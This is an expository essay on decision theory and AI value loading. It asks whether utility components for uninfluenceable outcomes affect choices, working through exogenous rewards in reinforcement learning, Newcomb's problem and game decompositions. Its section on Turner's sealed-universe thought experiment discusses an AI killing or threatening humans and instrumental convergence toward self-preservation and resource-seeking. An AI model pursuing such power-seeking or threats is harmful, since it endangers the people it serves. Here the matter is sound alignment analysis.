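# Whether an AI's utility function should cover outcomes it cannot influence

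## The question and the concepts it needs

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that has one picks the option with the highest expected number. Suppose a farm robot decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Rain damages its electronics, but carrying an umbrella slows it down. Its designer has already written a utility function with low numbers for getting wet and slightly reduced numbers for carrying the umbrella. But rain also waters the crops. Should the utility function cover that too? The robot can't control the rain, and rain seems to help the crops equally whether or not the robot carries the umbrella. So the designer may well want to leave the crops out of the utility function and avoid having to work out what rain is worth at each stage of the growing season.

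An agent cannot influence some things, such as the past or regions of space too distant to reach. Does the value its utility function gives to these things affect its choice of act at all? And do the people who give an AI its values need to specify that part of its utility function?

*An extended class of utility functions*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a general answer to the question about acts. It considers two utility functions, u and v, where no action available to the agent would change the value of v. An agent that follows u + v then makes the same decisions as one that follows u alone. For example, v might have one constant value in every universe containing humans. Any human would then act the same way whether they followed u or u + v. The author sets aside acausal trade, a kind of cooperation between agents who cannot affect one another but reason about one another's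 choices. The post was a technical check before a longer piece on "value loading", the task of getting an AI to act on the intended values, so the author already had the question about design in mind.

If the result carries over to design, it could save a lot of work, because an AI might not have to learn what people think about things nobody can change. People's actions show little of this. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) starts from the observation that humans care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. Its author calls this the value generalization problem and proposes to solve it by inferring some human values from others, as well as from behaviour.

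### Outcomes, features and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also has an umbrella case, about a person going for a long walk. It describes the choice in terms of acts (take the umbrella or leave it), states (rain or no rain, which the walker does not control) and three outcomes (wet, dry and encumbered, or dry and free). A walker who takes the umbrella therefore gets the same outcome whether or not it rains. This works for someone who minds rain only because it makes people wet. The farm designer's question is in effect whether to split that outcome into two, a dry robot beside watered crops and a dry robot beside parched ones, and give each a different number.

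For a utility function to cover things the agent cannot influence, an outcome has to be a complete way the world might turn out, including those things. The letter w, for "world", stands for one such outcome. A feature is an aspect of the world that a utility function can give weight to, such as how much rain falls on the fields, how many people are alive, or how clean a river is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of choosing a flat by size, location and cost, where the utility function gives a score to every combination of the three.

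Scoring every combination separately soon becomes laborious, but often the score can be calculated by adding up scores for individual features. *Separability*, a chapter on the structure of such scores, calculates the value of a central, 40-square-metre flat priced at £500 by adding subvalues for its size, location and price. If some features matter more than others, the subvalues can include the weights. A utility function is additive if it is a sum of parts, called components, that each depend only on their own features. In the robot's case, one component would depend on whether the robot is wet and what it is carrying, and another on how much rain the crops get. Whether human values are additive is a separate and important question.

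Utility in this sense is a measure of what the agent wants. It need not be pleasure, welfare or moral worth, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes it from these because writers still often conflate them. The same notes treat the objects of desire as possible states of the world. A person can want it not to rain tomorrow, or want a certain candidate to win, without being able to affect either outcome. The concept of a utility function therefore allows it to cover outcomes that the agent cannot influence.

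The agent usually doesn't know which world will result from an act, so it weighs the worlds by their probabilities. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(w|a) · U(w), summed over all worlds w.

U(w) is the utility of world w, and P(w|a) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent does a. For each available act, the agent multiplies U(w) by P(w|a) for every world and adds up the results, then takes the act with the highest sum. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "on the supposition that". A feature is causally fixed if none of the available acts affects it, and act-independent if the agent gives it the same probability whichever act it takes. On some readings, a feature can be causally fixed without being act-independent.

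Arbital's *Utility function* uses an ice cream example to show how much information utilities contain. No ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. Option A is an even chance of chocolate or nothing, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Option B is vanilla for certain, with an expected utility of 5. Option C is a 70% chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing, with an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the agent takes C. Doubling all the utilities changes the expected utilities to 8, 10 and 11.2. Adding 5 to each original utility instead changes them to 9, 10 and 10.6. The agent still takes C in both cases.

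This holds for every positive multiplier k and every constant c. Put k · U(w) + c in place of U(w) in the formula, and because the probabilities for each act sum to 1, the result is k · EU(a) + c. Every act's score is stretched by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so the act with the highest score stays where it was. (A negative k would turn the order upside down.)

Other changes to the utilities can alter the agent's choices, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the utility of chocolate is lowered from 8 to 6, chocolate is still best and getting nothing is still worst, but the expected utility of option C falls to 4.2 and the agent now prefers the certain vanilla. Utilities represent the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes as well as their order.

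For this reason, decision theorists usually count two utility functions as the same if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Such functions rank options the same way for every agent in every situation. The claim about u and u + v is different because a component for the crops is not constant. It is high in wet worlds and low in dry ones, so an agent that could bet on the weather or change it might act on the component. If the component makes no difference to this robot, that is because of what the robot can do and what it believes, and the equivalence may fail if the robot has other options.

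### Loading values and learning them

More knowledge of the world will not give an agent a utility function. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, says that a utility function contains information that an agent's beliefs do not, and connects this with David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A robot with a perfect forecast and complete knowledge of botany still will not prefer a good harvest unless its design somehow makes it do so.

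Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes the difficulty of writing a utility function by hand. In his example, a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness needs a function that assigns utility to possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so its definition must ultimately be written in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns more generally that a machine will act as its programmers programmed it, which may poorly match what they intended.

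Ernest Davis, whose reply to Bostrom appears in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20*, considers understanding ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems in AI. He points out that a machine able to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. If he is right, a designer gains less by leaving the crops out of the utility function, because a capable AI could work out for itself what farmers think of rain. Yudkowsky's point still holds, though, because a machine may understand what people value without pursuing it.

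The term "value loading" was still unfamiliar in 2012, when a LessWrong user reposted an article by Daniel Dewey from the wiki of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. One commenter did not know the term and counted this as its second appearance on the site. Another asked whether it just meant "value learning", an idea that LessWrong's entry *Value learning* traces to Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Bostrom's 2014 book brought the "value-loading problem" to a much wider public, and Yudkowsky credits him with the term. Dewey's article predates the book, but Bostrom directed the institute that hosted it, so the credit may still be right.

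Writers have used "value learning" in different senses. In Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 20* summarises it, value learning is one of several ways to cause an AI to pursue your goals. Programmers could also write the values in directly, select for them by artificial evolution, or train them in with rewards. They could build a machine that acquires values from experience roughly as humans seem to, or give it temporary values and replace these once it has the concepts to represent the intended ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses "value selection", "value learning" and "value loading" interchangeably for an agent's acquisition of values from programmers, other humans or its environment.

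Bostrom's distinction is more useful for the farm robot. Value loading is the whole task of giving an AI its values, and value learning is the version in which the AI infers them from evidence such as human choices. A programmer who writes values by hand can assign a number to rain even if nobody has ever acted on a preference about rain, but an AI that learns from choices may then have nothing to learn that number from.

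The expected-utility formula covers value learners as well. *Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's 2011 agent as one that holds a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it in the light of what it has done and observed. Armstrong writes the utility of a world w for an agent of this kind as

U(w) = Σ u(w) · P(C(u)|w), summed over all candidate utility functions u.

C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. Each candidate gives w a number, and the agent multiplies that number by the probability that the candidate is correct if w is the actual world, then adds the results. Dewey's article illustrates this with an AI that trusts its programmers completely. The candidate that ranks cake above death gets probability 1 in a world where they have told the AI that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have told it the opposite. The sum depends only on w,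 so, as a commenter on Dewey's article noticed, it is itself a utility function written in a complicated way. The question of which components of U affect choices therefore also applies to an AI that is still learning what to value.

A designer with terrible values could load them successfully, because "correct" here does not imply that the values are right. Armstrong explicitly does not take a moral realist stance, which would hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. By a moral fact he means only a fact that the agent's program treats as relevant to its morality.

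A commenter on *Superintelligence 20* separates working out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it what motivates an AI, and uses "value loading" only for the last of these. Another commenter replies that nearly all the difficulty then lies in the first two. Yudkowsky uses the term more broadly, for building superintelligences that want outcomes that are in fact good, which includes choosing the values. The narrower usage makes it easier to see what work the designer would avoid by leaving out the crops. Otherwise, someone would have to decide what rain is worth and formalise the answer before loading it.

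### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the designer proves that a component for the crops would never change whether the robot takes its umbrella. The proof establishes that the component doesn't matter in the sense that it has no effect on the robot's present choices. "Doesn't matter" can also mean, among other things, that what the component describes has no moral importance, or that the designer may leave the component out of the utility function, and the proof establishes neither of these.

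Whether an outcome matters morally is a separate question from whether an AI's utility function should cover it. A famine two centuries ago was terrible, even though no one can influence it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its topic as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. A proof within that theory uses no premise about what is good, so it can hardly show that an outcome beyond an AI's influence has no moral value.

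The proof also doesn't justify leaving the crops out of the utility function. It concerns the acts available to the robot now, but the utility function may stay in place for years. If the farmer later connects the robot to cloud-seeding equipment and its utility function omits the crops, it will treat a drought and a good wet spring as equally valuable, apart from their effect on its electronics.

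Whether an AI's utility function can omit some human values depends partly on how those values combine. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* considers whether people could get almost all they want from a superintelligence built with only a few of their values, the ones that scale. It notes that this assumes the values interact additively. If an omitted value multiplies an included one, the AI needs the omitted value too.

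Somebody who wants to leave a component out therefore has to check whether it cancels when the agent compares its options, and in what sense the agent cannot influence the relevant features, given its decision theory. They also need to know whether the values are additive or the value of what the agent can change depends on what it can't. Two further questions are what, if anything, human choices reveal about the value of features that no human could change, and what the AI will do if those features later come within its reach. Two related design problems follow. The first is how to make an agent treat its own values as outside its influence while it is still learning them. The second is how to handle hypotheses about the right values that also assign value to outcomes in worlds where those hypotheses are false.

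## When a component makes no difference to a choice

Suppose the farm robot's utility function is additive, so that U = u(x) + c(y). Here x stands for the robot's own condition and load, and y for the rain on the crops. Suppose also that y is act-independent. The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(w|a) · [u(x) + c(y)] = Σ P(x|a) · u(x) + Σ P(y|a) · c(y).

Because y is act-independent, P(y|a) is just P(y), so the last sum is the same for every act. Call it K. When the robot compares acts a and b, it gets

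EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(x|a) · u(x) − Σ P(x|b) · u(x),

and K has cancelled. Whichever act scores highest under u + c also scores highest under u alone.

The proof holds even if x and y are related, because the expected value of their sum is still the sum of their expected values. They are related here, since the robot gets wet only when it rains. The robot also doesn't have to know how much rain will fall. But K has to be finite, and the agent has to pick the act with the highest score. A robot that settled for the first act with a positive score might behave differently once its utility function included the crops, because adding K could raise an act's score above zero.

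In this example, rain has probability 0.3, getting wet has utility −10, carrying the umbrella has utility −2, and rain's effect on the crops has utility 100. Without the crops, taking the umbrella scores −2 and leaving it scores 0.3 × (−10) = −3. The crops add 0.3 × 100 = 30 to both, which makes 28 and 27. Taking the umbrella scores 1 higher either way, and would still do so if the effect on the crops had utility one million, or if rain ruined the crops.

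### The chance of rain does not cancel

The designer can leave out the value of rain to the crops, but the robot still needs a weather forecast. If the chance of rain falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the robot should leave the umbrella behind:

| Chance of rain | Act | Score without the crops | Score with the crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Take the umbrella | −2 | 28 |
| 0.3 | Leave it | −3 | 27 |
| 0.1 | Take the umbrella | −2 | 8 |
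| 0.1 | Leave it | −1 | 9 |

The break-even point is a 0.2 chance of rain, whatever utility is assigned to the crops. At that probability, the expected disutility of getting wet equals the disutility of carrying the umbrella.

Rain enters the calculation in two places. Its value to the crops is part of c(y), which cancels. It also affects how likely the robot is to get wet, and therefore how much the umbrella is worth, which does not cancel. The designer can therefore leave rain's value to the crops out of the utility function, but the robot's model of the world must still include rain.

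*Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) describes a vendor deciding how much stock to buy. The vendor's orders don't change how much customers want, but a vendor who ignored demand would order badly. Wan, Sinclair and colleagues warn that a policy that ignores such outside factors is not necessarily optimal.

Some outside factors affect neither the agent's reward nor the part of the world it controls, so the agent can ignore them. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) models factors of this kind and gives the example of birds flying overhead while someone walks a forest trail. Ignoring such factors can greatly reduce the agent's work. If the world has 100 features with two values each and the agent controls three of them, the part that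 matters has 8 possible states, compared with 2^100 for the whole.

### Many choices in a row

The robot chooses every morning, and its choice today can change its options tomorrow. If it gets wet, for example, it might spend the next day in the repair shed. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) extends the cancellation to sequences of choices like this.

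They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice. At each step the agent sees the state of the world, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning is the task of finding a good policy by trial and error.

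The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the state divides into a controllable part x and an exogenous part y, where

P(x', y' | x, y, a) = P(y' | y) · P(x' | x, y, a).

The primes mark the next state. The next y depends on the current y but not on the action or x. If it depended on x, the agent could change y by changing x. The weather can still affect the robot, since y appears in the second factor.

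The second assumption is that the reward is a sum, r = r_exo(y) + r_end(x, y, a). The first term, the exogenous reward, is here the value of rain to the crops. The second term, the endogenous reward, covers wet electronics and the burden of the umbrella, and may also depend on the weather.

Let V(x, y; h) be the highest expected total reward available with h steps left, m the average of a reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The Bellman equation calculates V one step at a time, as the best sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

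V(x, y; h) = max over a of { m_exo(y) + m_end(x, y, a) + γ · E[V(x', y'; h−1)] }.

Under the two assumptions, V is a sum V_exo(y; h) + V_end(x, y; h), and each part has its own equation:

V_exo(y; h) = m_exo(y) + γ · E[V_exo(y'; h−1)]

V_end(x, y; h) = max over a of { m_end(x, y, a) + γ · E[V_end(x', y'; h−1)] }.

The first equation has no maximum in it, because there is nothing to choose. It only adds up what the weather will bring.

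The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, m_exo(y) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum. If the split holds with h − 1 steps left, substituting it into the Bellman equation turns the expected future value into a sum of two expectations. The exogenous one depends only on y, since no action affects y', so it too can move outside the maximum. The terms left inside give the equation for V_end. So any policy optimal for the endogenous rewards alone is optimal for the full problem. Dietterich and his co-authors note that Bray had proved a similar result in an unpublished 2017 manuscript.

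Wan and colleagues count this work among the studies that filter out the exogenous process, and their warning about suboptimal policies follows directly. The warning doesn't apply to the theorem, though, because V_end still depends on y. In the experiments by Dietterich and colleagues, the exogenous reward was removed, but all the learners could still see the whole state, including the exogenous part.

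### Why the component still slows learning

An exogenous reward does no harm to an agent that already knows all the probabilities, but it makes it harder for an agent to learn from experience. In a talk on the paper, Dietterich and colleagues gave the example of training a car to drive someone to work as fast as possible. Most of the journey time depends on what other drivers are doing, so a good route tried in heavy traffic can look worse than a bad route tried in light traffic.

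Suppose the robot in the umbrella example doesn't know the odds of rain, and estimates the value of each act by trying it on many days and averaging the results. If it counts the crops, taking the umbrella brings 98 on a wet day and −2 on a dry one, a variance of 2,100. Leaving it brings 90 or 0, a variance of 1,701. Without the crops, the two variances are 0 and 21. In both cases the true averages differ by 1. To estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.5, the robot needs 84 days of each act if it leaves out the crops, and about 15,200 days of each if it counts them, which is over 80 years in total.

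Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always help. Dietterich and colleagues show that it reduces the variance of the total exactly when

Var(exogenous total) > −2 · Cov(exogenous total, endogenous total).

The covariance is negative when one total tends to be high while the other is low. If rain were worth only 10 to the crops, a robot without an umbrella would lose 10 and the crops would gain 10 on every wet day, so the total would be 0 whatever the weather. The robot could learn the value of going without an umbrella in one day. With the crops removed, its results would be 0 on dry days and −10 on wet days.

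Removing an exogenous reward requires knowing which part of the state is exogenous. A designer can sometimes specify this, but Dietterich and colleagues also built two algorithms that identify it from data. Both search for combinations of the state variables whose next values don't seem to depend on the action or on the rest of the state. One finds all the combinations at once, and the other, which is faster, adds them one at a time. A regression then predicts the reward from the exogenous part, and the learner trains on the part of the reward that the regression doesn't predict.

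Their first test used five days of hourly data from a mobile phone network with 105 cells. The learner set the signal strength at which phones could switch to another frequency band. Its reward fell as more users had low bandwidth, and the number who did depended heavily on how many people were using the network. In a simulator built from the data, learners with the exogenous reward removed settled on a policy after 165 steps. By then the ordinary learner had made only 73% of their improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

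The second test deliberately broke the covariance condition, with an exogenous variance of 0.235, below the threshold of 0.388. As the theory predicts, a learner that received the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than the ordinary one. But the two algorithms found further exogenous structure that the experimenters hadn't known about, and their learners were about as fast as the ordinary one. In a third problem, with 15 exogenous and 15 controllable variables, both algorithms learned clearly faster than the ordinary learner. These are gains in speed over a limited run, because none of the learners had time to reach the best policy in the last two problems.

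By 2023 Dietterich's group had provably correct algorithms for the case where the learner observes linear combinations of the exogenous and controllable parts. The algorithms can run while the agent is learning, and they gave substantial speedups on a range of synthetic problems.

Data may still not show that a feature is out of the agent's control. Efroni and colleagues point out that ruling out a small effect of an action on a feature can take an impractical number of observations. An action may also have a large effect, but only in a situation that the agent has to plan to reach. A robot that has never found the switch for the cloud-seeding equipment would collect years of data in which rain looks exogenous.

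Exogenous features can also make learning easier, because the agent doesn't have to experiment to find out about them. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) study what they call partially controllable processes, in which the agent already knows how its actions change the controllable part of the state but not how the exogenous part behaves. In two of their examples, a dam operator knows that releasing water lowers the reservoir by that amount but doesn't know how much will flow in, and a small investor can work out how a trade will change their own holdings but not where the price will go.

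In most reinforcement learning, an agent has to try actions that look poor in case they turn out to be good, so standard algorithms add a bonus to the scores of actions it has rarely tried. The algorithms of Maran and colleagues have no such bonus, because the river flows in at the same rate whatever the operator does, and the operator learns just as much about the inflow from one action as from another.

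They measure success by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps, the leading term of their bound grows as H²√(S_exo · K), where S_exo is the number of exogenous states. For a standard algorithm, the equivalent term is H²√(S_exo · S_end · A · K), where S_end is the number of controllable states and A is the number of actions. With 100 controllable states and 5 actions, the new term is smaller by a factor of √500, or about 22, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of this gain comes from assuming that the agent knows the controllable part in advance. In these problems, the agent only has left to learn what it can't influence, so the result is close to the opposite of the designer's hope of ignoring it.

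The examples also show that the label "exogenous" is sometimes only approximate. An operator's releases may change the surface area of the water in a reservoir, which affects evaporation and therefore net inflow. Maran and colleagues therefore restrict the example to reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation.

### Baselines and group scores

Many reinforcement learning methods remove terms that the action doesn't affect, without first working out which features are exogenous. Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π, which gives each action a probability π(a). After trying an action, they change θ in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. On average, the change is the gradient of the expected reward:

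Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · r(a), summed over all actions a.

Suppose the learner subtracts a baseline b, a number that doesn't depend on the action, from every reward. This subtracts b · Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) from the expected gradient. Since π(a) · ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the subtracted term is b times the gradient of Σ π(a). The probabilities always sum to 1, so that gradient is 0 and the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

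Individual changes do differ, and a well-chosen baseline makes them much less noisy. The baseline can vary with the weather, as long as the action doesn't affect the weather. The umbrella robot could subtract 100 on wet days and nothing on dry ones, which would remove the crops from its training signal.

Developers use group-relative scoring to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model or some other check scores each one, and the training method subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose four answers score 2, 5, 3 and 6. The average is 4, so the relative scores are −2, 1, −1 and 2, and training makes the second and fourth answers more likely. If something in the prompt leads the reward model to score every answer 10 points higher, the scores become 12, 15, 13 and 16 and the average becomes 14, but the relative scores stay the same.

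Some training methods sample a group of answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. Suppose a reward model added 10 points to every answer when the prompt asked about a good harvest, and nothing when it asked about a drought. The group average would also rise by 10, so the extra points would cancel and training would not pass the preference on to the language model. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which the extra points leave unchanged. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way, in every group and not merely on average. But if one prompt could draw answers about either harvests or droughts, and the reward model favoured the ones about harvests, those answers would gain relative to the rest of their group and training would make them more likely. (The group average is not quite independent of the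 answer being scored, because it includes that answer's own score. With four independently sampled answers, subtracting it shrinks the expected gradient to three-quarters of its size without changing its direction.)

### A universe in two sealed halves

Alex Turner's LessWrong post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* applies the cancellation to an AI and all of humanity. Turner imagines a universe with people in its left half and a powerful AI in its right half. The people give the AI a utility function at the start, after which neither side can affect or observe the other until the end of time. The people's utility function and the AI's are each the sum of a component for the left half and a component for the right.

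If the AI uses something like causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by what an act would bring about, then everything that happens to the people adds the same constant to the expected utility of every act. So the AI has no reason to kill the people or seek power over them. By the cancellation proof, this is true whatever value its utility function assigns to the human half. As long as the seal held, an AI that assigned a huge negative value to human survival would act exactly like one that assigned it a huge positive value. Turner mentions that under other decision theories the AI might threaten the human half anyway.

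Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. People often argue from this thesis that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would harm humans. Turner concludes that this inference usually holds, but that it depends on the environment as well as on the AI. One commenter pointed out that an AI alone in its half might still want to preserve itself, improve its own thinking and gather resources, so the example does not refute the thesis itself. Turner agreed and edited the post to make clear that the criticism applied to the step from the thesis to harm.

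The seal doesn't make it easier to get the AI to do something good with the right half. Human values are still complex, and an incomplete measure of them will still lead to poor results when the AI optimises it. Training may also still give the AI a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. Another commenter thought the seal would make the task harder, because people couldn't watch what the AI does and correct it, so they would have to get the values right the first time.

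Several exchanges under the post concern whether the stakes in this universe are lower. One commenter objected that this depends on how much people care about the right half. If they care about it as much as their own, an AI that wastes it destroys half of what they could have hoped for, even though they never see it. If they hardly care about it, they lose little from a bad AI, but they would also have gained little from a good one. As another commenter put it, you can lower the stakes of any alignment problem "by not caring about the outcome".

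Turner replied that an AI which can't kill you is less dangerous than one which can. Most mistakes in its values would also leave the right half merely worthless, since an AI would need to understand human values fairly well before it created people there and made them suffer. This seems correct. Unless people place some value on their own half being destroyed, the seal can only reduce the harm they suffer from a bad AI. But the objection is right that the remaining harm depends on their utility function. Although the AI can't affect what happens in the left half, the people who choose its values do affect what it does in the right half, so they still have to decide what they want there.

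## What counts as fixed under different decision theories

The cancellation proof works only if a feature is act-independent, meaning that it is equally probable whichever option the agent takes. But someone who says that an AI cannot influence a feature usually means that the feature is causally fixed. A causally fixed feature may not be act-independent, because one event can be evidence about another without affecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. An agent's act can also be evidence about something it does not affect, and decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should take that evidence into account when it chooses.

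### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

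If utility equals dollars, the utility function has two components:

U = 1,000 (if the agent takes both boxes) + 1,000,000 (if the opaque box is full).

The second component depends on a causally fixed feature, since nothing the agent does now can change whether the box contains money. A designer might therefore delete that component. The table shows the expected utilities before and after the deletion, where q is the probability a causal agent assigns to the box being full.

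| Agent | Utility function | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Complete | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| Causal | Second component deleted | 0 | 1,000 |
| Evidential | Complete | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Evidential | Second component deleted | 0 | 1,000 |

A causal agent takes both boxes with either the complete or the shortened utility function, because it always calculates that doing so gains 1,000. An evidential agent takes both with the shortened function but one with the complete function, provided the predictor is slightly more accurate than chance. If the predictor is right with probability p, the agent compares 1,000,000p for taking one box with 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 for taking both, and takes one whenever p is above 0.5005.

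The theories differ in the probability by which they multiply the component. Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory separates the factors that the agent may influence from those that it may not. Let K be a full specification of the factors it may not influence. The agent works out how well an act would do under each K, and then averages the results using P(K), which doesn't depend on the act. A component c(K) therefore adds

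Σ P(K) · c(K)

to the score of every act, and cancels. An evidential agent uses P(K|a), the probability of K given that it takes act a. The same component adds

Σ P(K|a) · c(K),

which can be larger for one act than for another. So for a causal agent it is enough that the feature is causally fixed, whereas an evidential agent must also regard it as act-independent. The two theories agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when acts are probabilistically independent of states and both theories give each outcome the same probability for a given act and state. Newcomb's problem violates the requirement of independence.

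### Managing the news

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, distinguished an act's news value from its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals, and argued that genuine expected utility measures efficacy. David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". As Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that the theory favours acts that bring good news about the world even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem gets good news about what is in it, but leaves with $1,000 less than they could have had, whatever the box contains.

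Evidential decision theorists reply that if many people play, those who take one box win about $990,000 on average, while those who take both win about $11,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality, since anyone who found the million would have been $1,000 richer if they had also taken the transparent box. They can accept that before the predictor guesses, it is rational to become disposed to take one box, and still hold that taking one box afterwards is irrational.

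*Two-boxing is irrational* disputes how causal decision theorists use the word "if". A person who hasn't decided yet thinks they will very likely get only $1,000 if they take both boxes. The paper argues that this person can reasonably say "if I were to take one box I would get more", and that it would be bizarre for them to say that taking both would bring them $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist evaluates the same sentence while holding the contents of the box constant, so the two sides disagree about which possibilities to compare, and more evidence about the predictor wouldn't settle that disagreement.

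In a survey of professional philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. To know whether the second component matters, the designer of an AI only needs to know how the AI will choose, not which group is right.

### Evidence the agent already has

Some cases seem to count strongly against evidential reasoning. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) discusses one that Yudkowsky devised, in which a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum actually protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of them, compared with 8% and 11% among people without it. But most chewers have the gene, so chewing seems to be evidence of a higher risk of death, and an evidential reasoner might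 give up gum for that reason.

Oesterheld replies that this depends on how the gene leads people to chew. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. If someone instead decides by reading the study and applying evidential decision theory, their decision need not be evidence about whether they have the gene.

Suppose the farm robot usually carries its umbrella when the forecast is bad. To a neighbour, the umbrella is then evidence of rain. But the robot has already read the forecast, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about the weather. Rain is therefore act-independent for the robot, and the rain's value to the crops cancels when the robot compares its options, even if it is an evidential agent.

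But suppose the robot can't read the forecast, which only reaches it as an inclination to take the umbrella or leave it. By its own reckoning, the chance of rain is 0.6 if it takes the umbrella and 0.1 if it leaves it. With the utilities used earlier, taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 100 − 2 = 58, and leaving it scores 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 9. Without the crops, the scores are −2 and −1, so the robot leaves the umbrella behind. An evidential robot with the complete utility function would carry an umbrella as a way of getting good news about the harvest. (If it noticed its inclination before choosing, the effect could disappear, because the inclination would already contain the evidence.)

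Whether a feature is act-independent depends on both the feature and what the agent knows when it decides. The same component of a utility function might cancel out when a robot with access to its own forecast compares actions, yet affect the choices of an otherwise identical robot without that access.

### A prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

The other players in a game are also outside an agent's control. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If we subtract 3 from one player's payoff whenever the other cooperates, the amount subtracted depends only on the other player's choice, which the first player can't affect.

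| Game | Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Original | Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Altered | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Altered | Defect | 2 | 1 |

In both games, a player gains 2 by defecting rather than cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. Defecting is always the best reply, so a causal agent defects in both. But in the second game, mutual cooperation gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each player 1. There is no longer a dilemma, because the best choice for each player individually also leads to the best outcome for them together.

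Game theorists call such a term nonstrategic. *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines a nonstrategic game as one in which each player's payoff depends only on the other players' strategies. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), Candogan and colleagues split every finite game into a potential component, which captures what the players have in common, a harmonic component, which captures the conflicts between them, and a nonstrategic component, which contains the rest. Two games are strategically equivalent, in the sense used in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025), if and only if their difference is a nonstrategic game. The original and altered dilemmas differ by a nonstrategic game, so they are strategically equivalent.

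A standard way to choose one representative from each family of equivalent games is to remove the nonstrategic component, which is a player's average payoff for each choice by the other player. If the other player cooperates, the average of 3 and 5 is 4, and subtracting it leaves −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the other player defects, the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, which leaves −0.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. Mutual cooperation is again worse than mutual defection, at −1 against 0.5, so this simplification also removes the dilemma.

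Candogan and colleagues show that the nonstrategic component doesn't affect a game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own, but is fundamental to how efficient those equilibria are. Someone predicting what causal agents will do can therefore ignore this component, but they need it to judge whether a binding agreement would make those agents better off.

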